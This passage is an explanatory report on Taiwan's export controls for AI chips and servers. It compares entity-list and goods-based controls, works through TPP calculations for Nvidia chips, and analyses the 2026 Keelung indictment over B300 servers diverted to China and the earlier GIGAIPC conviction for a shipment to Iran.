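The International Trade Administration updates the entity list after meetings with other ministries. It takes most of the names from the sanctions and control lists of the United Nations Security Council and friendly governments. The list includes the Taliban and al-Qaeda. According to OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions lists, some of the entities may have nothing to do with high technology.

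The best-known Chinese companies on Taiwan's export control list are Huawei, which designs AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, and SMIC, which manufactures chips for other companies. The Taipei Times reported that both, along with several subsidiaries, appeared in a new version of the list on the agency's website on June 14, 2025, without a public announcement. The ministry confirmed the change the next day, according to Focus Taiwan (2025). WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025) reported that the ministry had added 601 entities from countries including Russia, Pakistan, Iran, Myanmar and China, bringing the total to 10,844.

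Taiwanese exporters then had to get a permit before shipping to either company, and customs officers could stop shipments that lacked one. The agency's statements don't limit this requirement to particular goods, while some press reports mention only strategic high-tech commodities. EY's guide supports the broader reading because it treats any sale to a listed buyer as controlled. Under either reading, a company that ships an AI server to Huawei without a permit risks only an administrative penalty.

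The listing seems to have changed little in practice. TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025) reported that Taiwanese technology companies saw little impact because they had already pulled back from the two firms. TSMC, for example, had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American rules.

### What changed on June 9, 2026

The agency updated the entity list again on June 9, 2026, the day of Bloomberg's first report on wider controls. It added 265 entities and removed 13, bringing the total to more than 11,480, according to its press release on 中央社訊息平台, *國際貿易署更新戰略性高科技貨品出口實體管理名單 新增納管265個涉武擴活動實體*. The update covered only buyers and did not add AI chips or servers to the control list.

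Many of the new names had little to do with AI. 林 (2026), in *經部新增265實體管制 鎖定伊朗無人機、北韓金流網絡、中港轉運網絡*, mentions Iranian drone suppliers, a North Korean computer company and a North Korean bank. The agency also added trading companies in Hong Kong and the Chinese city of Yiwu. Experts told 林 that governments increasingly list the intermediaries that help sanctioned organizations buy sensitive goods, because traders in third countries often forward the goods.

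### The catch-all rule and its warning signs

The catch-all rule is for buyers and goods that are on no list. An exporter may need a permit if it learns, through its own checks or during the sale, that the product could help someone develop or produce nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, missiles or other military arms. EY gives six warning signs:

- The customer or its purchasing agent won't explain what the product is for.
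- The product doesn't fit the buyer's business, as when a small bakery orders a sophisticated computer.
- The product is too advanced for the destination, such as chipmaking equipment for a country with no electronics industry.
- The customer declines routine installation, training or maintenance.
- The customer offers more than the market price or unusually good payment terms.
- The final destination on the documents is a freight company.

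The ministry has a longer checklist of suspicious circumstances, with a declaration for exporters to sign. It can also notify individual exporters that exports to a particular buyer need a permit.

Several of the signs would fit a company that buys AI servers for resale to China. A reseller doesn't need the servers installed at its own address, and it may well give a freight company's warehouse as the destination. Price is a weaker clue for AI hardware, since honest customers also pay extra when chips are scarce. But a warning sign is only a reason to look further. If the exporter investigates and finds that the real user is a Chinese shopping website, the catch-all rule doesn't cover the sale because it has nothing to do with weapons, though it may still break American rules.

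### Buyers that are on no list

Suppose someone registers a company in Shenzhen in March and orders 20 AI servers in April. The seller checks the company's name against the entity list and finds no match. The customer says it will rent computing power to online retailers, which is plausible. The seller needs no Taiwanese permit unless the servers are already on the control list. If the ministry later discovers that the company is a front for Huawei and lists it, the owner can register another company.

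Intermediaries can be established, well-known companies. In 2024 TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip matching one TSMC had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

Even a government that keeps adding names to its list will usually be behind the buyers. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), a Washington think tank's analysis of the American list, argued that procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing gradually loses its value. Washington had added no names since October 2025. That pause matters for Taiwan, which takes most of its names from other governments. Taiwan has also missed some older American entries. A Taiwanese researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) recommended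 reviewing companies that the United States listed before 2022, but advised against copying every American decision.

Another remedy is to cover the subsidiaries of listed companies automatically. The United States introduced such a rule in 2025 for companies at least half owned by listed entities, then suspended it. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing announced that the suspension would last until January 10, 2027, according to *Taiwan SHTC List* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese company that sells export-control software. Even in force, the rule would not cover a shell company held in a relative's name.

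### How a control on goods works

Under a control on goods, the exporter checks the product's specifications against the control list before considering the customer. It would have to name the new company in Shenzhen in an application before the servers left Taiwan, and it could no longer defend itself by saying that the buyer was not on any list.

The original American rule of October 2022 (BIS, 2022) listed goods, covering both advanced chips and computers containing them. Taiwan would need to cover both too, because a company could otherwise avoid a control on chips by shipping them inside a server.

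The government would still check the buyer, but before the shipment and with more information than the seller has. An official flowchart, *戰略性高科技貨品(SHTC)輸出許可證審查作業流程圖*, gives the International Trade Administration three working days for an ordinary permit application. If the buyer is on the entity list or a separate watch list, or seems doubtful for another reason, the ministry responsible for the product has ten working days to judge whether the stated use makes sense. Taiwan's offices abroad and other agencies have 15 working days to check the buyer. The trade administration then considers their opinions and those of an American unit that helps with the checks. Disputed cases go to a meeting of several agencies, which adds ten working days, and cases that raise policy questions can take another 15.

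With a control on goods, customs officers can also check shipments at the port by opening a crate and comparing the model number with the declaration. They cannot learn who owns the buyer by inspecting the crate. Smugglers can still label servers as ordinary computers or give a false destination.

*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI, made the same case about chipmaking machines. It recommended controlling them by technical performance and normally refusing licenses to export them anywhere in China, because controls on particular companies left gaps.

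### AI hardware on the existing dual-use list

Taiwan's long control list already covers some computers. Its dual-use entries are modeled on the European Union's, which rate a computer by its "adjusted peak performance". This measure counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers and multiplies their rate by 0.3 for most processors or 0.9 for vector processors. The European limit is 70 weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second.

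Scientists need very precise numbers, each stored in 64 binary digits, or bits, to simulate the weather or a nuclear explosion. Governments wrote the export controls on computers with such uses in mind. AI models work well with much less precise numbers of 16, eight or even four bits, so a chip designer can remove most of the 64-bit circuits and use the space for faster AI calculations.

Nvidia did this with the B300, one of its recent AI chips. According to Nvidia's specifications, the older H200 can do up to 67 trillion 64-bit calculations per second, so a server with eight of them has an adjusted peak performance of

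8 × 67 × 0.3 ≈ 161 weighted teraflops.

Eight B300s together manage only about 10 trillion, which gives

10 × 0.3 = 3 weighted teraflops.

Even with the higher multiplier, the B300 server would reach only nine. The ordinary processors in each server add too little to change the result.

If Taiwan uses the European limit, a company probably already needs a permit to export an H200 server, but not a server with the newer and much faster B300. The ministry can't fix this by lowering the old limit, because a limit low enough to cover B300 servers would also cover a great many ordinary servers.

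The list appears to cover even less when companies sell AI chips separately. The European chip entries concern particular types, such as chips that withstand radiation and certain programmable chips, and none seems to cover an ordinary AI processor. The 18 items that Taiwan added in February 2026 don't cover one either. Hamamoto sorts them into 3D printers, equipment and components for advanced chipmaking, and quantum computers. One entry is for "CMOS" integrated circuits, a term that would describe nearly every modern processor, but the European version covers only circuits designed to work near absolute zero.

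Taiwan's list is out of date partly because it is based on international arrangements that are decades old and hard to change, according to a March 2025 investigation by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, all 42 members, including Russia, must agree to a new entry. The investigators noted that Japan and the Netherlands had introduced their own controls without waiting, and recommended that Taiwan do the same and review its list regularly. Taiwan isn't a member of Wassenaar, so it doesn't need the members' consent to add AI chips.

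### Total processing performance

The formula for total processing performance (TPP), the American measure that Taiwan may copy, is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers.

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Most AI chips are faster with shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length makes the speeds comparable. If the result differs between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

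Nvidia's specifications for the H200 give 3,958 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. But this assumes that the chip can skip half of the calculations because the values are zero, a feature called sparsity. The American rules use the speed without it, which is 1,979 trillion:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP.

For the B300, Nvidia gives a speed of 108,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for a board with eight chips, this time without sparsity. Each chip therefore does 13,500 trillion:

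13,500 × 4 = 54,000 TPP.

The same calculation gives 2,368 for the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia made for China.

| Nvidia chip | TPP of one chip | Adjusted peak performance of an eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | about 2 |
| H200 | 15,832 | about 161 |
| B300 | 54,000 | about 3 |

The B300 is more than three times as powerful as the H200 when measured by TPP, but a server full of B300s is about as powerful as one full of H20s by the older measure.

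The main American control covers data-center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) of at least 5.92. Without the density test, a company could split a powerful processor into several small chips, each below the limit. For servers, the United States assesses each chip individually and does not add up their TPP. Eight H20s have a combined TPP of nearly 19,000, but putting them in one server doesn't bring the server under this control.

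### What matching American policy on the H200 would mean

Since January 2026, BIS has applied a second set of limits to license applications for China. It considers chips case by case if they have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China*. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. The H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800, is comfortably within both limits. The MI325X, from Nvidia's competitor AMD, only just qualifies with a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS may have chosen the TPP limit with that chip in mind. The B300 exceeds both limits, and BIS still refuses to license it for China.

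To close the gap that Kung described, the ministry would need to set its limit near the American figure of 4,800 rather than 21,000. The 4,800 limit determines whether an exporter needs an American license, while the 21,000 limit affects only the chance of getting one. If Taiwan controlled chips only from 21,000, its list would not cover the H200, and someone who shipped H200 servers to China without an American license might still not be committing a crime in Taiwan.

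The ministry would then have to decide how to handle applications for chips that Washington sometimes allows. If it matched American policy, it would refuse direct shipments of H200s from Taiwan, and legal sales would continue to go through the United States. Taiwanese manufacturers would lose very little, because American rules already prohibit them from making those direct sales.

Taiwan could hardly administer the whole American policy by itself. One of the January conditions caps a chip's sales to China at half its sales in the United States, measured in TPP, and the ministry in Taipei has no easy way to check that. Requiring applicants to show an American license would be simpler. Taiwan's rules would then follow each change in Washington without a new notice, but the American government would in effect decide which Taiwanese exports to China were allowed. Taiwan could also refuse H200s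 whatever Washington does, which would protect its own security interests but might annoy Nvidia and an American president who wants the sales.

### The costs of a broad list

The largest burden may fall on exports to countries other than China, because goods on the general control list need permits for those destinations as well. Foxconn has about 40% of the world market for AI servers, and Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn and Inventec have much of the rest, according to Tom's Hardware. These Taiwanese companies sell mostly to large American customers. If Taiwan lists AI servers, they will need permits even for uncontroversial shipments to Texas.

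The three-year permits for companies with approved compliance programs would keep the paperwork manageable for big manufacturers. Smaller traders would have more paperwork per server, though they are harder for the government to supervise. A separate list for China, like the ministry's list for Russia and Belarus, would spare exporters this extra work, but a server declared for Malaysia would then need no permit, and the ministry would lose the chance to check the buyer. Because smugglers often send servers through third countries, the general list seems worth the extra work.

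A TPP limit can also cover consumer goods. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,285 and so came under the American controls in 2023. Nvidia responded with a slower version for Chinese gamers. Taiwanese companies such as Asus make many of these cards, and a rule that treated their buyers like data centers would create many permit applications for little benefit. The ministry could exempt cards not designed or sold for data centers. But some buyers put gaming cards in AI servers, so the ministry might keep a limit for the most powerful ones.

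This problem will grow because consumer chips get faster every year. A fixed limit eventually covers products that nobody meant to control, while manufacturers design new products to stay just below it. The American rules of 2022 also limited how fast chips could exchange data with each other. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, Nvidia's modified chips for China had a slower connection but kept most of their computing power, and BIS considered them "nearly comparable" for training AI models. Taiwan would need engineers who can review the limits at least once a year, or it would have to rely on Washington's.

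Announcing controls in advance also lets buyers stockpile. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), a report by the American government's auditors, found that BIS enforced its chip rules before the public comment period ended partly to prevent this. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained one of its leading models on Nvidia chips bought before the 2022 controls. Chinese buyers have time to do the same before Taiwan's controls take effect.

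A control on goods would also not cover remote use of the hardware. A Chinese company can rent AI servers in a foreign data center and use them over the internet, without any server going to China. An expert consulted by the Control Yuan said that Taiwan's export rules cover technology only when it relates to goods, and do not cover important data. The ministry would probably need different legal powers to control remote access.

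Taiwan's leaders have other reasons to hesitate. They had already expressed discomfort about restricting an industry that had made Taiwan's stock market the fifth largest in the world, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align with US* (2026). The Control Yuan's expert recalled that two attempts to pass a law protecting sensitive technology had failed because the proposals were too broad and companies objected. Companies that sold to China feared losing business, while those that competed with Chinese companies wanted more protection.

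That history is a reason to prefer a short list of powerful data-center chips and the servers that contain them. A few large manufacturers would bear most of the cost, and they already have to check their customers under American rules. The list would also cover exports to the new company in Shenzhen as well as to Huawei. The entity list would still be useful for everything below the technical limit, including less powerful chips and ordinary components that Huawei might want. It is also easier to enforce than its gaps might suggest. Six of the seven American export enforcement actions that CSIS counted in 2026 involved violations of the American entity list.

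## The Keelung case: Nvidia and Super Micro employees charged in August 2026

In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people in Taiwan's first known criminal case over AI servers sold to China. The defendants include an Nvidia manager and two sales managers from Super Micro. Because exporting the servers to China was not itself a crime, the prosecutors charged the defendants with forging documents and betraying the companies involved.

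### Searches and arrests from May to July

The case grew out of a drug investigation, according to SETN's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* (2026). On May 20 investigators searched 12 locations, including the suspects' homes, and the next day prosecutors said they were seeking to detain three people. They suspected the three of using false paperwork to ship Super Micro servers to China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to the Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026).

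The prosecutors said the three "fully knew" that the United States strictly regulates sales of these servers. Knowing this was not an offense in Taiwan, but it could help explain why someone would falsify documents. From the start, the prosecutors named forgery under the Criminal Code as the offense.

On June 29 investigators searched Super Micro's Asia-Pacific headquarters in New Taipei and two Taiwanese companies, Albatron and Chief Telecom (王, 2026, *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人*). Albatron distributes Super Micro's products, and Chief Telecom rents out data center space. Prosecutors questioned six people and asked the court to detain three, arguing that they might coordinate their stories or destroy evidence. The court agreed, and two others were released on bail of NT$100,000 and NT$50,000 (葉, 2026, *快訊／走私輝達晶片到中港澳 青雲主管、美超微2業務羈押禁見*). By then prosecutors suspected breach of trust as well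 as forgery.

The Nvidia manager, whom prosecutors identified only by his surname, Chang, was the last suspect detained. Investigators searched his home and workplace on July 24, and prosecutors announced his detention four days later, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan detains Nvidia employee in Super Micro probe, Taiwan media says* (2026). CNA's *輝達晶片伺服器銷中案第3波搜索 輝達經理遭收押* (2026) reported that seven suspects were in custody.

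Taiwanese law limits detention during an investigation to four months, so prosecutors had until about September 20 to charge anyone detained in May. They filed the indictment on August 24.

### The order for 130 servers

The following account is the prosecutors'. No verdict had been reported by mid-November.

The servers contained Nvidia's B300 chips, which American rules bar from sale to China. Nvidia and Super Micro sell such servers only to buyers on an approved list. These buyers must document who will use the servers and for what, and may not resell them. For orders of eight or more servers, staff from both companies also inspect the site where the buyer plans to install them.

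Two men surnamed Chen ran Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese company that sells servers. In February 2025 they decided to buy AI servers for resale and got their company onto the approved list. In July they found a Chinese buyer and, with help from employees at other companies, planned an order for 130 servers. They presented Flying Tiger as the final user and said the servers would run in a rented data center in Taiwan.

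On September 8, 2025, the president of Flying Tiger signed a statement to that effect and promised to follow American export rules, according to 葉 (2026), in *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查*. Two days later, a group from Nvidia and Super Micro inspected the data center. Some of the visitors knew that the space Flying Tiger had rented lacked the room, power and bandwidth for 130 servers, but they kept this from their colleagues. Chang then emailed his superiors that the check was complete and asked them to approve the order, and Super Micro agreed to sell.

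Focus Taiwan described three transactions, of two, 64 and 64 servers. After Flying Tiger had received the first two, the original Chinese buyer could not pay, so the group found other buyers in China. Of the first 66 servers, 50 went to China through Indonesia and 16 went directly. Eight of the last 64 went through Japan and Hong Kong to mainland China, with the help of a Japanese company that some of the defendants had set up. In total, 74 servers reached Chinese buyers and 56 never left Taiwan.

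*Nine indicted over AI server exports*, a Reuters report by Lee and Blanchard, says the defendants meant to send those 56 to a company in Japan, but customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped them. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk, citing Bloomberg, says instead that the coast guard intercepted them in May. Both agencies could have played a part.

### What the servers were worth

Prosecutors said that the Chen in charge of Flying Tiger made a profit of $21,205,531 (about NT$675 million) by reselling the 74 servers, according to *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026). That is about $287,000 per server. The prosecutors' statement, as the press reported it, does not give the servers' value.

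The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) put the price of a B300 server in China at around $1 million, close to double the American price. On that estimate, the 74 servers were worth roughly $74 million in China, or around $40 million at American prices. The $21.2 million can hardly be the total sale price, because Flying Tiger would have sold scarce hardware for about half its American price.

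### Who the nine defendants are

| Defendant | Position | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Chang | Manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office | Breach of trust and forgery |
| Lin | Sales manager at Super Micro's Taiwan branch | Breach of trust and forgery; aggravated breach of trust in a related case |
| Wang | Sales manager at Super Micro's Taiwan branch | Breach of trust and forgery |
| Lu | Chief executive of Albatron | Breach of trust and forgery; aggravated breach of trust in a related case |
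| Tsai | Project manager at Chief Telecom | Breach of trust and forgery |
| Chen | President of Flying Tiger | Breach of trust and forgery |
| Wang | Head of Long Wins, a trading company | Breach of trust and forgery |
| Yu | Head of Chance See International, a customs broker | Breach of trust and forgery |
| Ho | Head of Quintai Electronics | Aggravated breach of trust in a related case only |

The prosecutors charged eight people over the servers and charged Ho only over money that allegedly went missing from Albatron, so some reports count eight defendants and others nine. Neither count includes the other Chen, who ran Flying Tiger and allegedly made most of the money. He was still at large in August, and the prosecutors had not indicted him.

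The prosecutors call Chang the core figure because Nvidia's approval depended on him. They allege that he hid that Flying Tiger lacked money and that the payment came from a Chinese company. Lin allegedly explained the review process to Flying Tiger and put it in touch with Chang. His colleague Wang found out where the servers were going, and Lin agreed to give him a share of the proceeds to keep the sale secret. Lu arranged for Flying Tiger to buy through Albatron, while Tsai helped make the data center story believable. Wang of Long Wins passed on information about another Chinese buyer.

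In the related case, Ho allegedly gave Lu four false invoices to hide where the proceeds went, and about NT$39.16 million ($1.2 million) left Albatron as a result. Albatron is a listed company, so prosecutors charged Ho, Lin and Lu under the Securities and Exchange Act. Ho and Lin did not work for Albatron, but Article 31 of the Criminal Code allows a court to convict outsiders who join an offense that depends on someone else's position.

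### Where the five-year maximum comes from

Prosecutors asked for five years in prison for Chang and three others, which 王 describes as the statutory maximum. This maximum is unrelated to the identical one in Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act.

The press reports do not give article numbers for the main charges, but the figure is consistent with the Criminal Code. Article 342 punishes breach of trust with up to five years in prison, and Article 210 sets the same maximum for forging a private document. Article 215 sets a maximum of three years for knowingly making a false entry in a business document.

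A court can combine sentences for separate offenses, so a defendant convicted of several could spend more than five years in prison. But if a single act breaks several provisions, Article 55 requires the court to sentence the defendant under the most serious one. The prosecutors may have treated the scheme as a single act, since they described five years as the maximum. In that case, adding an export charge under the Foreign Trade Act might not have raised the maximum.

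Reports differ on the sentences prosecutors sought. The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026), an AFP report, said up to five years for seven defendants, while the Associated Press said five years for four. Both can be correct if prosecutors sought shorter terms for the other three. Prosecutors asked the court to be lenient with Ho and Lu, who had confessed and cooperated.

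TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia Manager Among Nine Indicted Over China Chip Sales* reported that prosecutors sought prison terms of up to six years on charges including illegal exports and embezzlement. The longer term probably reflects the securities charges, since Article 171 of the Securities and Exchange Act sets a prison term of three to ten years when the company loses at least NT$5 million. "Illegal exports" describes the alleged conduct but was not one of the charges.

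### What the companies and defendants say

Nvidia said in August that it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations, but by November it was openly defending Chang. *Nvidia pressed Taiwan over indicted manager* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's representatives objected to the charges in conversations with Taiwanese political officials and argued against investigating Chang at all. The officials said they could not intervene. Nvidia also asked TSMC for advice, but TSMC declined to get involved.

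Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had investigated thoroughly and "found no indication that our employee knew of the alleged diversion effort". It said it had contacted the authorities to provide information they had requested and to look after its employee. A spokesman for the Keelung prosecutors said his office had not known about Nvidia's contacts with the government.

Nvidia's denial, as quoted, covers whether Chang knew that people at other companies were diverting the servers, but not whether he knew that the data center was too small when he reported the inspection as complete. A court could find that he misled his employer about the site without knowing that the servers would go to China, although his lack of knowledge would make it harder to prove that he wanted anyone to profit illegally.

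Super Micro told the Associated Press that its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of two of its former employees, and that it would keep strengthening its export checks. This is compatible with SETN's account of a drug investigation, because Super Micro could have started helping after the first arrests in May. Neither Nvidia nor Super Micro is a defendant. US prosecutors have charged Super Micro's cofounder in a much larger smuggling case, and he has pleaded not guilty.

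Bloomberg could not reach Chang for comment. Prosecutors said he had avoided the important details and tried to shift the blame, which suggests he has not confessed. The news reports contain no public reply from the other defendants apart from the confessions of Ho and Lu.

Under Taiwan's Code of Criminal Procedure, a court cannot convict a defendant solely on his own confession or that of someone who took part in the offense. Lu's account could still be valuable evidence against the others, especially if emails and payment records support it. The district court was hearing the case in mid-November.

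### What the prosecutors have to prove

To prove forgery in the narrow sense, prosecutors must show that someone made a document in another person's name without authority, and that it could harm the public or another person. A company president who signs a false statement in his own name has not committed that offense. If he wrote the statement in the course of business and knew it was false, Article 215, which has a lower maximum penalty, may apply. Flying Tiger's statement of September 2025 was a promise about where the servers would go, and it was not a lie if the buyer meant it at the time and changed his mind later. The allegation that the two Chens had found a Chinese buyer in July matters because, if true, it suggests the promise was dishonest when it was made.

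To prove breach of trust, prosecutors must show that someone handling the affairs of another person or company violated his duty and caused them a loss, and that he intended either to harm them or to gain illegally for himself or a third party. The charge fits Chang, Lin and the Super Micro manager Wang fairly well, since their employers relied on them to check buyers. The heads of Flying Tiger, Long Wins and the customs broker owed Nvidia and Super Micro no such duty, so they could be convicted of it only as accomplices of someone who did.

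Loss could be the weakest point in the prosecutors' case. Super Micro apparently sold the servers at its normal price, and Albatron advanced the money, so it is not obvious that either Nvidia or Super Micro lost anything on the sale. The prosecutors said the defendants had increased the companies' compliance costs and damaged Taiwan's international image. The higher compliance costs could count, because Article 342 covers harm to "other interests" as well as property, but damage to the country's image is not a loss to an employer. Nvidia, presumably the company Chang is accused of betraying, is defending him, which weakens the prosecutors' position, but they can bring the charge without a complaint from Nvidia.

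To prove an export charge under the new controls, prosecutors would have to show only an intentional export to mainland China without a permit, not a loss or a betrayal. This would be easiest for the 16 servers that went there directly. For the 50 sent through Indonesia and the eight sent through Japan, prosecutors would also have to prove that the defendants knew the servers would continue to China.

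### What only an export charge would reach

Neither of the main charges in the Keelung case would apply to the owner of a small company who openly sold its own servers to a customer in Shenzhen and had never promised anyone he would keep them, because he would have forged nothing and betrayed no employer. Under the new controls, the sale would be a crime if he had no permit.

The same applies if a company's owners and managers all agree to sell to China. Chang's alleged offense depends on his having deceived Nvidia, and a manager has not deceived his employer if the employer fully understands the sale. The Foreign Trade Act would also let the court fine the company, whereas the Criminal Code offenses in the Keelung case apply only to individuals.

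Document charges also depend on what paperwork the seller required from its customer, which an export offense would not. Nvidia and Super Micro required Flying Tiger to name the final user and promise not to resell, largely because of American export controls. If they had required less, the defendants would have had less to falsify, and prosecutors would have had a weaker case over the same 74 servers.

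But document offenses would remain useful after the change, particularly when the authorities stop a shipment in time. Using a false document to obtain servers is an offense even if the servers never leave Taiwan, and attempted breach of trust is also a crime. Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act has no clause on attempts, so for the 56 servers that stayed in Taiwan, the existing charges may be stronger than an export charge would have been.

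## Earlier prosecutions for exporting controlled technology

Prosecutors in Taipei have used the export offense in the Foreign Trade Act against GIGAIPC, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese computer maker Gigabyte, over a shipment meant for Iran. The Taiwan High Court (臺灣高等法院) upheld the company's conviction in January 2025. The judgment is a good guide to what prosecutors would have to prove if the ministry made China a controlled area for AI servers. In October 2026 prosecutors in New Taipei charged ten people with fraud, forgery and money laundering, rather than the export offense, over military-grade chips that allegedly reached Chinese missile builders.

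### GIGAIPC's shipment to Iran

Gigabyte set up GIGAIPC in 2018. That December its sales manager, Liu, took over an order from a company in the Iranian city of Isfahan. The order included 15-inch and 17-inch industrial panel computers, which are screens with built-in computers. Another Taiwanese company had made them, and GIGAIPC was reselling them.

GIGAIPC tried to export the goods three times. On December 12 it declared them for Iran as goods that were not strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC), but it withdrew the shipment because the airline would not carry the lithium batteries. On December 17 it declared them for Iran again. Because of the destination, a customs officer checked the product catalogs and found that the "indicator panels" on the form were computers, which needed a permit for export to Iran. GIGAIPC had no permit and withdrew the shipment again. A week later it declared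 the same goods for a logistics company in Hong Kong, and customs let them through.

Taiwan's control list has four parts: dual-use goods, military goods, and separate lists of sensitive goods for North Korea and Iran. The panel computers were not especially advanced, but they counted as SHTC because the Iran list includes electronic control equipment for machines. The customs officer told investigators that any complete computer or phone is an SHTC if it is going to Iran or North Korea, while a mouse or keyboard is not. The defense produced a 2022 official assessment that a product with the same specifications was not an SHTC, but the assessors had checked only the dual-use list.

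Declaring Hong Kong as the destination of the goods removed the permit requirement. Exporters would be able to avoid the requirement for AI servers in the same way if the ministry put the servers on a separate list for China, but not if it put them on the general control list.

### What the sales manager knew

Liu admitted the offense, but GIGAIPC's lawyers argued that she had not known the goods were controlled or would continue to Iran. The High Court agreed that she had not known they were controlled when the company made its first two declarations. The freight company had supplied the customs code and advised that the goods needed no official assessment. But on December 18 her colleagues told her what customs had decided, and the court held her responsible for her actions after that.

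Liu's own messages were the most damaging evidence against her. The Iranian customer set up a Skype group with Liu, the freight company and his shipping agent in Hong Kong. He wanted the goods to go straight from Taiwanese customs to Hong Kong. Liu replied that sanctions prevented her company from shipping to Iran, and that a direct transfer would "have record in custom". She had the goods returned to GIGAIPC first, and the court saw this as an attempt to make the Hong Kong shipment look like a separate sale. The agent kept pressing her for a delivery date because other cargo for Iran was waiting. Liu later told friends in a private chat that the goods had gone to Hong Kong and on to Iran.

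Prosecutors cannot count on finding messages this frank. A seller who never asks a Hong Kong buyer where the AI servers are going would leave much less evidence. The court found that Liu acted with full knowledge, so the judgment does not show how judges would treat a seller who only suspected the real destination.

### Whether the goods have to arrive

GIGAIPC's lawyers also pointed out that nobody had proved the computers reached Iran. The court held that it was enough that they left Taiwan with Iran as their intended destination. The Chinese verb in Article 27, 輸往, means to export toward a place, and customs clearance, the last point at which Taiwan can control an export, happens before the goods can have arrived anywhere.

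This reading would make AI server cases considerably easier to prosecute, because prosecutors would only have to prove that the exporter meant the server to go to the mainland, without tracing it from a warehouse in Japan to a data center in Shanghai.

The judgment's implications are less clear for servers that customs officers stop in Taiwan. The court's emphasis on customs clearance could help a defendant whose goods never left the port. But the trade bureau called the refused declaration of December 17 a violation, although nothing had left Taiwan. The bureau imposed no penalty because the violation was minor and the company's first.

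The lawyers also made the constitutional argument from Interpretation No. 680, that the Act leaves too much of the offense for the ministry to define. The court disagreed because Article 13 states the purpose of the controls and limits them to SHTC and controlled areas. It reasoned that people could foresee that the listed goods would be weapons or related to making or operating them. An AI server rented to online retailers doesn't fit that description well, but neither does a panel computer for a factory. The judgment does not bind other courts, but it makes a similar challenge to a notice on AI servers less likely to succeed.

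### The company's duty to train and check its staff

The High Court held that a company whose employee commits the offense can be fined only if it failed to supervise the employee properly, because the constitution allows punishment only for one's own fault. The court expected companies to train their staff, divide up the work so that someone can catch a mistake, have managers check sales while they are under way, and reward or discipline employees afterwards. A court cannot convict a company that actually runs such a system just because one employee broke the law.

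GIGAIPC's chairman said that the department responsible for controlled goods might have overlooked the panel computers because Gigabyte had not made them. When the trial judges asked about training and product checks, the company's representative had no records to show and said that hackers had locked more than 100 gigabytes of the company's data. Liu could approve orders of up to 100 units by herself, and the general manager usually signed the papers after the goods had left. On December 19 an assistant copied the general manager into an email that put an official assessment of the computers on hold, and the company never sent them for assessment.

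After the authorities began to investigate, a Gigabyte employee messaged Liu with advice to tell investigators that the goods had gone to Hong Kong and that nobody knew where they went next.

After the judgment, server manufacturers have good reason to keep records of their training and checks, which could serve as a defense if a salesperson smuggles servers. A small trading company whose owner arranges the sale could hardly use that defense, because the owner is the person who should have stopped it.

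### The sentences in the GIGAIPC case

The Taipei District Court fined GIGAIPC NT$500,000 (about $15,400) in January 2023. Both sides appealed, and the High Court upheld the fine two years later. The maximum fine at the time of the shipment was NT$1.5 million, half the current maximum.

Prosecutors had asked for the maximum fine, NT$1.5 million, and said even that was trivial for Gigabyte. They argued that the company's legal staff had helped Liu mislead the trade bureau, and that Liu and the general manager had kept their jobs and still handled exports to Iran. The High Court replied that the district court had already weighed the company's poor attitude against other factors, such as the very small size of the shipment. It ordered no confiscation.

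The High Court decided Liu's case separately, and that decision is final. The judgment against the company finds that she committed the offense, which carried up to five years in prison, but does not state her sentence.

The fine probably cost GIGAIPC less than the compliance work that followed. Its representative told the trial court that the company had since had to answer more than 1,800 compliance queries from American banks.

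### Hong Kong and Macau

The computers cleared customs on the third attempt because Hong Kong was not a controlled area. In a September 2023 letter to the High Court, the trade bureau listed the same six controlled areas as the 2022 notice and did not name Hong Kong or Macau. Taiwan also has a separate statute for its relations with the two territories, so both are almost certainly still outside the controlled areas.

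This matters less when Hong Kong is only a stop on the way. Liu's shipment was a crime even though the paperwork named a Hong Kong company, because she knew it was going to Iran. If China became a controlled area for AI servers, prosecutors could apply the same reasoning to a server sent through Hong Kong to Shenzhen, but not to one that stayed in Hong Kong. American rules, by contrast, restrict advanced chips for Hong Kong and Macau as well as the mainland.

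### The New Taipei indictment over military-grade chips

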